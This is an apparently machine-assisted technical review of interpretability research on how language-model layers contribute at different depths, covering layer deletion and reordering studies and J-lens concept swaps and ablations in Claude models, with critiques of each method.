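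Deleting a layer can't show which of its thousands of features mattered. For example, if a layer writes both "Texas" and "say Austin" to the residual stream, deleting it removes both contributions at once. Deletion also leaves in place what earlier layers wrote. A layer in a region full of integrative content could therefore still be easy to remove, because it adds little of its own.

### Four proposed stages

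Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 open models with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens from the Pile for most measurements. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers. The models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy.

Within that range, the effect depended heavily on depth. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though GPT-2's predictions changed little. Middle layers could be removed or swapped with less damage. Swapping them did less harm than removing them, so their presence seems to matter more than their exact order.

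Lad and colleagues used this pattern, along with other measurements, to propose four stages of inference.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention heads focus on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features for meaning | Probes for word sense are most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens is still uncertain |
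| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, and the logit lens becomes more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons become common, and MLP outputs grow |

The first two stages roughly correspond to integrative features and the last two to output features. But the deletion results barely distinguish the second stage from the third, because both fall within the robust middle of the model. The evidence for that boundary comes largely from the logit lens, which missed words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the J-lens detected. Some of the uncertainty in the second stage may therefore come from the logit lens itself.

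A less prominent result from the swaps is better evidence for a change halfway through. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, Lad and colleagues compared a layer's output in its new position with its usual output and that of its neighbours. In the second stage, an MLP block moved one place earlier produced output closer to that of the block it replaced than to its own usual output. In the third stage, the output of MLP blocks stayed much the same after a move, and was nearly at right angles to that of their neighbours. The earlier blocks seem to adjust to the state of the stream, while the later ones have more fixed and specialised effects. Attention blocks followed no single pattern. They became more redundant in the second half of GPT-2 but more sensitive to position in Pythia.

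The evidence for ensembling includes a test of whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than single neurons, and occasionally better than the model itself. The comparison favors the probes because they learn to answer one yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

To test the last stage, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made its final prediction more confident, and repeating layers at 80–90% of its depth also improved benchmark scores. These results are consistent with the last stage sharpening the prediction, but the increase in confidence is weak evidence on its own, because anything that enlarged all the differences between token scores would also cause it.

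The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that a layer may take part in several stages. The NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration", and its abstract calls the scheme a hypothesis rather than a framework.

### Do the middle layers share a representation?

A layer can use another layer's output only if both represent content in a similar way. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares a model to an assembly line of painters who each add a few strokes to the same canvas. If the painters all understand the canvas in the same way, it matters little which painter worked on it last.

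In the 32-layer Llama2-7B, skipping or swapping middle layers did little harm, but the first and last few layers were much more sensitive. In Llama2-13B, the activations formed four or five groups by cosine similarity: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group, and the last one or two. Some of this similarity is automatic, because each layer adds to a vector that already contains the earlier layers' output. Skipping and swapping layers gives better evidence that the middle layers share a representation, since skipping a layer should do serious harm if the layers on either side use different directions for the same content.

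Sun and colleagues then changed long stretches of middle layers at once in Llama2-7B and BERT-Large, an older model that fills in missing words. The changes ranked as follows, from least to most harmful.

| Change | How it works |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All the layers receive the same input, and their averaged output goes through them again, for three passes in all |
| Random order | The layers run in a shuffled order |
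| Reverse order | The layers run from last to first |
| Parallel | As in looped parallel, but with one pass |
| Skip | The layers do not run |
| Repeat the centre layer | Copies of one layer replace all the others |

Running the layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them, so many of them still add something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. The researchers conclude from the last row that middle layers share a representation but perform different functions. This is plausible, but repeating one layer could also fail because it adds nearly the same vector a dozen times, which swamps everything else in the residual stream.

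The result for looping has a simple partial explanation as well. If $M$ layers run in parallel on the vector $h$, averaging their outputs gives

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_k(h),$$

so each layer's contribution shrinks to $1/M$ of its normal size. Extra passes restore some of the lost strength. That would explain why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that some layers contribute only once others have supplied the right input, and both explanations may be true.

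Layer order mattered most for mathematical and abstract reasoning. Running layers in parallel gradually lowered scores on most benchmarks, but it did much more harm on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. We would expect this if the middle layers compute intermediate results that later layers need, at least on tasks with several dependent steps.

### What the second half of a model affects

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured that dependence directly. They skipped layer $s$ in Llama 3.1 70B and calculated how much the contribution of each later layer $\ell$ changed:

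$$\frac{\lVert (h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell) - (\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert},$$

where a bar marks the run with the missing layer. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, because a late layer might depend on an earlier one only occasionally. A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ does the same thing with or without layer $s$.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, although it affected the output probabilities about as much. Late layers therefore act on the prediction largely independently of one another, as we would expect if they mostly write output features.

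The researchers also skipped layers only at token positions up to a chosen point and measured the effect on later positions. Except for a few layers at the very top, layers in the second half had almost no effect there. The small number of layers left for late features to act through can't fully explain this, because a layer just past the midpoint still has nearly half the model above it.

Several other measurements change at about the same depth. Layers add less relative to the size of the stream, and the drop is especially sharp for attention. These additions tend to point against the existing vector in much of the first half, which would erase content, but tend to reinforce it after the midpoint. The logit lens also begins to converge on the final prediction around the midpoint. The results come mostly from ten GSM8K problems, with further checks on other Llama and Qwen models.

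Csordás and colleagues also asked whether harder problems use more layers. Their depth score averages the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's importance $e_\ell$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}.$$

For a four-layer model with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. Reversing the importances raises it to 3. In the real model, the score was no higher for harder maths problems or for factual questions with more steps. The researchers infer that the model doesn't break problems into parts and combine the results.

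The score doesn't fully support that inference. It measures importance as influence on later positions, so it would not detect extra steps in the late layers at the answer position itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows that a model can combine at least two steps in one pass, since it gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The narrower finding, that harder problems don't shift computation into later layers, could still be true.

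Their final comparison suggests that larger models spread similar work over more layers. The researchers fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B version, and the most accurate maps were between layers at the same relative depth. This supports comparing models by relative depth, though the larger model could still do computation that the smaller one doesn't, even where the linear fit is good.

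### Early guesses and later revisions

Even if the second half of a model mostly acts on the current prediction, it may do more than polish a guess made in the first half. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. At the first layer of Pythia, the lens's top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. About 80% of those early guesses changed by the final layer, and almost all did for rarer tokens.

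The researchers interpret this as a model predicting from word frequencies until it has enough context. But the frequent words may come from the tuned lens, whose trained offset favours common tokens whatever the prompt. Gupta and colleagues checked for this bias by training a lens that updated on the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. This rules out one source of bias but not the offset, because the lens learns from the model's full probabilities, which favour frequent tokens even where another token comes next. Removing the offset would be a more direct check.

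The same problem affects their finding that easy words appear earlier. In Pythia, words such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 of 32, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. But a lens that always showed "the" would seem to predict every "the" correctly from the first layer. This problem affects the results for factual answers less. The first token of a three-token answer emerged at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12, presumably because "New York" makes "City" easy to predict.

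In an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens, Gupta and colleagues took Pythia's activation at the answer position in a sentiment task, where the options are "positive" and "negative". They inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D if the insertion was early, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it was beyond a transition layer. By that depth, the activation had evidently fixed which kind of answer the model would give, and later layers no longer replaced it with information from the prompt. In the lens's output, the valid options first appeared among the top tokens at about the same depth, usually within the first half of the model.

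Describing the later layers as "refining a guess" is accurate for some predictions and misleading for others. In a multiple-choice task, the later layers choose among a few prepared options. For a rare noun or the first token of a long name, the eventual answer may not become the logit lens's top prediction until late in the model. Logit-lens results from Llama 3.1 70B also show little agreement with the final top five before the midpoint, so much of the later layers' work in that model is forming a prediction in the first place.

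### How long the integrative range can be

The J-lens results place the workspace in Sonnet 4.5 between about L38 and L92. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers largely stop contributing to later computation at about L50, and prediction neurons appear at around the same depth in the models that Lad and colleagues studied. If Sonnet is similar, more than three-quarters of the proposed workspace lies in the second half of the model, where what each layer adds mainly affects the current prediction.

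The two findings are compatible if content can remain in the residual stream after the process that wrote it has ended. Skipping a layer tests only what that layer adds. At L80, a lens could still read a "Texas" feature written at L40, even if the layers in between added nothing that later layers needed.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed the old content as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the whole vector at one token with an uninformative average and measured how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic prompt, every token mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and erasing one later had minimal effect. By the second half, the model had apparently moved what it needed from those tokens to the position where it produced the answer. The pattern was less clear on a two-step factual question.

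This conflicts more directly with a workspace that shares its contents across positions all the way to L92. It conflicts less with one that does most of its sharing between L38 and L50, then holds the contents at the answer position for later layers to use. The individual prompts come from a much smaller model than Sonnet, so they aren't conclusive. Measuring the J-lens's relay heads by depth would be more informative, as would repeating the erasure on prompts where the model has to carry a concept into a long reply. Interventions on single concepts can also distinguish content that later layers use from content that remains unused.

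### Reasoning training and reused layers

Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to move the boundary. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning, with the base models they came from. It found no significant difference in the share of layers they used effectively. That share also stayed about the same across tasks ranging from everyday sentence completion to competition maths.

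Writing out long reasoning may help by moving the extra steps into the text. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found that as problems required more consecutive steps, answers without written reasoning became less accurate, while answers with it stayed roughly as accurate. On two sets of maths problems, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points across three models. Each intermediate result the model writes goes back into the first layer as input, so the model can build on it without needing more layers.

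Some researchers have instead searched for a better sequence of layers for each question. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) found that repeating layers helped more than skipping them, and that allowing both helped most. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reproduced the advantage of allowing both in six models, with gains of 31 to 68 percentage points on maths problems.

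A layer sequence counts as valid if it produces the right answer, so these gains show what can be achieved with some sequence, not what the model could achieve unaided. Trying many sequences also makes it more likely that one succeeds by chance. If each altered run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 runs would succeed on about 64% of the questions. The results do show that the standard order is often not the only one that works, which agrees with the shuffling experiments.

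*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a reason for this flexibility. It argues that many layers make similar estimates and that extra depth helps mostly by averaging out their errors. If the errors are independent, averaging $L$ estimates divides the mean squared error by $L$, so doubling the number of layers halves it. Predicting facts still required two groups of layers with different functions, but averaging could happen within each group, so a model can have both distinct stages and redundant layers.

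The depth at which layers are dispensable also depends on how a model generates text. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that its most dispensable layers were concentrated in the first 40–60% of the network. With eight layers removed, no two of them consecutive, the model retained 94% of its GSM8K accuracy, but it retained only 40% when the selection could include consecutive layers. A test that removes one layer at a time would not detect this difference.

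Looped models, which run the same layers several times, help separate a layer's function from its distance to the output. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the Ouro and Parcae models went through stages in each loop that resembled those of an ordinary model. These stages can't depend only on how few layers remain, since an early loop reaches its last stage with whole loops still to run. But the comparison concerns how layers mix information between tokens, so it doesn't establish that output features appear at the end of every loop. Ordinary models converted to use loops kept their original first and last stages outside the loop and repeated the middle ones. Another looped model, Huginn-0125, showed no stages like those of any known ordinary model.

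## Changing one concept at chosen layers

A researcher can change a single direction in the residual stream and leave the rest of the vector alone, rather than delete a whole layer. If the model's answer changes in the expected way, later parts of the model use what that direction represents. Repeating the edit at different depths shows when they use it. The timing of that use is the main practical difference between an output feature and an integrative one.

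### Ablation, steering and the coordinate swap

Most of the edits described here come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses J-lens vectors as the directions to change. Steering adds some amount of the vector for a token $t$,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_t,$$

and ablation removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v_t$. The coordinate swap exchanges one concept for another. The researchers put the vectors for a source concept and a target concept side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute

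$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Applied to $h$, it gives the amounts of the two vectors whose combination best approximates $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps those two amounts.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and $h$ is (5.6, 0.8, 7). Then $h$ contains 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and 7 units of something unrelated. The swap changes this to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", which gives (4, 4, 7). Before the swap, a dot product would have given 4 for "ant" instead of 1, because the two vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this. Since the two vectors are equally long in this example, the swap leaves the length of $h$ unchanged.

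The researchers usually swap the coordinates at every token position and across a band of layers. Simply swapping them again at the next layer would undo the first swap, so the coordinates have to stay at their swapped values. This is presumably what the paper means by a "clamped" swap.

### Why the depth of an edit matters

An edit can come too early. If the model hasn't yet identified the animal as a spider, both coordinates are near zero, so exchanging them does almost nothing. Later layers can also restore "spider" from the unchanged prompt. An edit comes too late if the layers that retrieve the number of legs have already read the vector.

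Changing an integrative feature should therefore change the answer only within a limited range of layers that ends before the output. A later edit might still raise the score of "ant", but not the score of "6". Changing an output feature should affect the answer all the way to the last layer, because the unembedding converts that feature directly into token scores.

### From eight legs to six

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" inside the model changes its answer from "8" to "6". Neither animal's name is in the prompt or the answer.

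Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap moved the matching answer to the top of the model's predictions in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, the difference between the models may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the successes, because each swap had to produce one particular new answer.

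A swap could also succeed because the intermediate concept's J-lens vector already contains some of the answer. Averaging over prompts can leave some of a concept's frequent consequences in its vector, so the vector for "ant" might include a small component for "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it had worked through that component, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

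In another example, the exchanged directions are even less likely to contain a hidden answer. The prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" when the model was happy and "switch" when it was sad. Exchanging the directions for these two strategies reversed the model's choice in both cases. A general "repeat" direction shouldn't favour either letter, since repeating a choice means B as often as A.

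### Steps in mental arithmetic

The clearest evidence about depth comes from giving Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model needs to compute 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues recorded at which layers each number reached the top of the J-lens, and separately tested at which layers changing the number changed the answer.

For the second test, they averaged the model's activations over many prompts where an intermediate result had some other value, and subtracted the average for prompts where it had its true value. They then added the difference to one layer at a time. This method doesn't use the J-lens, so it is an independent check on the readings.

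| Value | Reaches the top of the J-lens | Changing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | About L71 | About L71 |
| 42 | About L79 | About L79 |
| 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

Changing 21 had no effect at earlier or later layers. The first sum therefore behaves like an integrative feature with a narrow range, while the final answer behaves like an output feature.

Swapping these numbers in Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompt shows that later steps operate on them. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A fixed association between "63" and some answer can't explain both results. The J-lens also showed "doubled" before the multiplication, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

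Swapping did not work equally well for every number. Swapping the 7 had only a partial effect. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially none, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes the related point that the J-lens finds the variables a model uses but shows little about how the model computes them unless researchers intervene.

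In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half mostly affected the current prediction. In Opus, two intermediate steps took effect at L71 and L79, apparently at the position where the answer was due. Layers that affect only the current prediction could therefore still carry out several steps of reasoning about it, so layers at this depth can contain integrative features as well as output features.

### Is the J-space part special?

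Successful swaps show that the model uses J-lens directions, but other directions for the same concept might work as well. This is a concern for verbal reports because J-lens vectors are constructed to point in directions that raise their tokens' scores.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space component, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

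In the report test, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it. The researchers swapped the item for another and checked whether the new one was among the model's top five predictions. In a similar test of reasoning, they built vectors for the unspoken intermediates in 90 two-step prompts by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways and asked different questions about it. The J-space component of these vectors, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for about 10–15% of their variance.

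| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in the top five | Reasoning: new answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the rest works by putting the new concept back into the J-space at a later layer. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant coordinates at their original values, the remaining effect fell from 28% to 6%. But holding them fixed also keeps restoring the original concept, which works against the new one, and this could explain part of the fall.

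The contrast is also weaker for reasoning than for report. At 28%, the rest was nearly half as effective as the J-space component, so the rest clearly has an effect when the researchers let later layers respond normally.

In the report test, the researchers also rescaled both components to the same size, which complicates the comparison. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, while the rest has about 97%. If a unit of the J-space component raises a word's score by 4 and a unit of the rest raises it by 1, the J-space component has four times the effect at equal lengths, but the two contribute about equally at their natural lengths. The test therefore shows which component has more effect for its size, not how much each contributes in ordinary use.

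The injected-thought test described earlier distinguishes whether a model can report a concept from whether it is about to say it. The researchers added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. The model usually reported the right concept when asked, but it didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply. The J-space component worked nearly as well as the J-lens vectors when each was added at its most effective strength, while the rest produced few reports even at strengths several times larger. So these vectors aren't output features at the positions where the researchers added them, even though the lens used to find them is based on effects on output.

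### Tasks that don't follow the swap

If "Spanish" were simply part of how the model represents a Spanish passage, replacing it with "French" should affect every task that depends on the language. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the swap on the question's tokens, using eight passages and four kinds of task.

| Task | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" |
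| Use the language to find another fact | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez as a famous author, and the franc replaces the peseta |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Still detects it |

The name of the language appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so its presence didn't predict whether the model needed it.

The researchers conclude that flexible tasks use the J-space and automatic ones bypass it. Another possible explanation is that the model has more evidence available for some tasks than for others. Every word of the passage is a cue to continue in Spanish, and the swap on the question leaves those words unchanged. A task that needs the name of the language may depend on a single summary of the passage's words. Varying how much of the passage the swap covers would help separate these explanations.

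A test on eleven passages with fixed line widths found a similar pattern for character counts. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties turned a reported "46" into "65". When the question asked for the first letter of the count, the answer changed from "F" to "S". The same swap didn't affect where the model broke the line, but the lens showed no number tokens in the line-breaking task, so the swap had little to exchange. The model can therefore use a character count without these directions, though the result is weak evidence about what would happen if they were active.

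Differences in question wording can also affect such comparisons. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares flexible tasks with a matched alternative and requires the correct label to appear in both prompts or neither. When the paper deliberately broke this rule, the measured difference rose from 0.089 to 0.113, about 26%.

The reasoning also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of an automatic task, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The review quoted above warns that it's easy to read too much into this kind of post-hoc analysis. In a stricter test, someone else would classify the tasks before anyone ran the swaps.

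### One country, several questions

An integrative feature should be useful to more than one later process. Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap to replace the concept "France" with "China" at chosen layers while the model processed prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53%. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, month and animal swaps together in 34 of 96, and number-word swaps in none of 48.

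When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new one often moved up the list of predictions, as if the change had been too small. Swaps worked better when the original activation aligned closely with the concept's J-lens vector. This alignment was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words poorly match the directions it uses. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that the method can work for some numbers, but the model had computed those numbers rather than read them as words.

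At least some swaps fail because the directions used do not match the concepts well. J-lens swaps worked much less often when a concept's name was several tokens long. The template lens has a vector for each whole word, and its swaps worked about equally well at every length. For example, swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for only the first token of each name did not.

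These results are stronger evidence of broad reuse for countries than for concepts in general. A 40% success rate doesn't mean that the J-space mediates 40% of computations, or that the other 60% avoid middle-layer concepts.

### Removing many concepts at once

Swaps test concepts that researchers chose in advance. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. Wider bands gave stronger ablations.

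In tests on fourteen tasks, even the strongest ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd word out, or copying an answer from a passage. It lowered scores on translation, summarisation, analogies, cipher decoding, sonnet writing and two-step questions to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. It also greatly reduced scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. The ablation affected scores on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read its intermediate results back from the text.

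This fits the idea that the J-space carries intermediate results, but the two groups of tasks also differ in the form of the answer. Most of the robust tasks offer a few options or a passage to copy from, while most of the fragile ones require the model to produce its own words. Both groups include factual recall, with the multiple-choice questions in the robust group and TriviaQA in the fragile one. Long answers also give errors more chances to accumulate. If an ablation had an independent 2% chance of spoiling each token, only about 13% of 100-token answers would have no spoiled tokens.

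The protection for likely next tokens doesn't cover words that the model plans to output later. Removing a planned rhyme could ruin a sonnet even if the model's abstract reasoning were intact, so the battery can't distinguish damage to intermediate concepts from damage to planned output.

### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The paper's appendix contains the most direct test of whether a concept's function changes with depth. The test adapts the inclusion/exclusion paradigm from psychology, in which people either give a response that comes readily to mind or deliberately avoid it. Dehaene and Naccache say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they suggested this method.

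Each prompt implied a concept without naming it. One sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues kept the 63 items on which the probability of the implied word was at least 0.85 under the first instruction and at most 0.15 under the second. They then ablated the J-lens vector for the implied word in one of two bands of layers.

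| Ablation | Probability of "France" when asked to name it | Probability of "France" when asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 0.85 | At most 0.15 |
| Early, L38–L54 | Almost unchanged | Rises about fivefold |
| Late, L75–L92 | Falls | Falls further |

Dehaene and Naccache give the bands as layers 9–13 and 18–22. These numbers match the paper's figures if the 25 sampled layers run from 0 to 24, since 9/24 is 38% and 22/24 is 92%. Each band therefore covers five sampled layers, with four untested layers between the bands.

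The researchers conclude that the model needs the early representation of "France" to suppress the word, but not to name it, while the late representation is closer to an intention to say it. As a control, they made an equally large edit to another concept from the same category. This made the model slightly worse at avoiding the word, but much less so than removing the implied concept did, so general disruption can't explain the whole effect.

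In neuropsychology, a double dissociation occurs when one lesion impairs the first of two tasks but not the second, and another lesion does the reverse. It is useful because a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't easily explain both results. This experiment fits the definition if we score each task by success, because early ablation impairs only avoidance and late ablation impairs only naming.

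The late half of that pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Late ablation makes "France" less likely under both instructions, which counts as a failure when the model should name France and a success when it should avoid naming it. Any edit that stopped the model from saying "France" would get the same scores, even if it also destroyed the model's ability to follow the instruction. A better test of avoidance would be whether the model still names a suitable alternative, such as Spain, as often as before.

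The late result also follows partly from the method. Near the output, the J-lens vector for "France" approaches the direction that the unembedding uses to score "France", so removing that vector lowers the score almost automatically. By the researchers' measure, the experiment shows a selective effect in the early band and general suppression in the late one, which isn't a true double dissociation.

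The early effect is more surprising, since removing a "France" direction made "France" more likely. But this result also has a weakness, because the probabilities for the chosen items were already close to 0 or 1. Suppose the probability of "France" is 0.95 when the model should name it and 0.02 when it should avoid it. An edit that multiplied the odds by 5.4 in both tasks would raise the first probability only to 0.99, but would raise the second to 0.10, about five times its original value. The effect would look selective even though the odds changed by the same factor in both tasks. Comparing changes in the odds would show whether the effect was selective. The researchers' explanation still seems more likely, because it's hard to see why removing "France" would make the model generally more inclined to say it.

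The early representation may still play a part in naming even though naming stays intact, because the layers after L54 could restore "France" from the croissants and the Louvre before the late band uses it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found this kind of recovery in models that run the same layers repeatedly. It reports that later computation can restore a single deleted direction but not the wider J-space content, so ablating one direction underestimates what the ablated layers contribute.

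The experiment is good evidence that a representation with one label can have different effects at different depths. It doesn't show where between L54 and L75 the change happens, whether it is sudden, or whether "France" is one feature throughout. The J-lens uses a different vector at each layer, so the early and late vectors could pick out separate features with the same label, or one feature whose direct effect becomes more important as fewer layers remain.

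### The planned rhyme

A rhyme that a model chooses in advance is hard to classify even at a single layer. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

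A feature can represent a word the model will say later without being an output feature. At the start of the line, the feature for "fight" is integrative under the definitions used here, because its main effects pass through later computation and it needn't raise the score of the next word. It also affects the choice between "coming" and "morning", which the model makes before it reaches "fight". At the end of the line, a representation of the same word can act as an output feature.

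The change from "coming" to "morning" has a simpler explanation. "Morning" and "light" often occur together, so the "light" vector might promote "morning" directly, without the model planning a line around its rhyme. Measuring the vector's effect on "morning" in unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from this association. The rabbit poem in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence of planning, because the edits there worked only at the line break.

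### Edits that take the model outside its normal range

A swap at normal strength is a fairly gentle edit, but a stronger one can create combinations that the model never produces on its own. In the earlier example, doubling the change takes "spider" from 5 units to −3 and "ant" from 1 unit to 9. Ordinary sentences may never produce a negative amount of "spider" together with so much "ant". The extra 25 successes at double strength therefore show that the model can respond to large changes along these directions, but they are weaker evidence about its normal computation.

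Ablation has a related problem, because it may add misleading information as well as remove useful information. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tested models in which one part broadcasts a signal to a receiver that has its own memory. With the signal intact, one model correctly answered 332 of 512 questions that required combining information. The best possible predictor using only the receiver's memory would average 271. Setting the signal to zero, replacing it with an average or taking it from another case reduced the model's score to between 114 and 117. The receiver evidently failed to use the information in its own memory, so the drop was larger than the value of the missing information.

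The choice of method made more difference on questions that the receiver could answer by itself. Zeroing or averaging the signal changed the number of correct answers by −14 to +17, while substituting a signal from another case reduced it by 8 to 76. These experiments didn't test the J-space, but J-space ablation could have the same problem. A useful check would be to replace a concept with one from another prompt and compare the damage with that from deleting it.

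Edits can also be too narrow to have an effect. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at several stages of training, and reports that they develop readable representations before those representations affect the output. But it added each direction at only one site, and limits its claims to edits of that kind. The successful swaps in Claude covered every token position and often many layers. When a broad edit succeeds where a one-site edit fails, the reason may be that the broad edit overcomes more of the model's redundancy.

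### Tests outside Anthropic

Gurnee and colleagues cite independent evidence that predates the J-lens. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate answer in two-step questions, then changed the final answer by editing the directions that lens gave. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on averaging derivatives over prompts, as the J-lens does.

More recently, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* ablated concepts in open models, including Qwen, an ordinary model, and the looped models Ouro and Huginn. It then checked how often correct answers stayed correct.

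| Direction removed | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept that the question is about | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| An unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unrelated word is a control, and it shows that this kind of edit doesn't disrupt the models by itself. Removing the question's concept changed a substantial minority of answers. The others survived because the models either also represent the concept in other directions or restore it afterwards. The effect of removing an answer depends on architecture, as the differences between the models in the second row show. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* attributes these differences to how closely each model's internal states resemble its token vectors.

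Anthropic also published commentaries by outside researchers. According to Anthropic, the one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Others can try swaps on Neuronpedia (2026), an interpretability platform with ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models were easy to overdo and worked better across fewer layers. Because researchers can adjust the layers and strength until an edit succeeds, they should choose these settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

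Lenses may also be less reliable in small models. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The paper tested readings, not swaps, but if the lens finds poor directions in a model, a failed swap there is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept. The naming and avoidance experiment would be worth repeating on a larger open model, since it needs only short prompts and could include the layers between the two bands.

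## How middle-layer representations compare with global workspace theory

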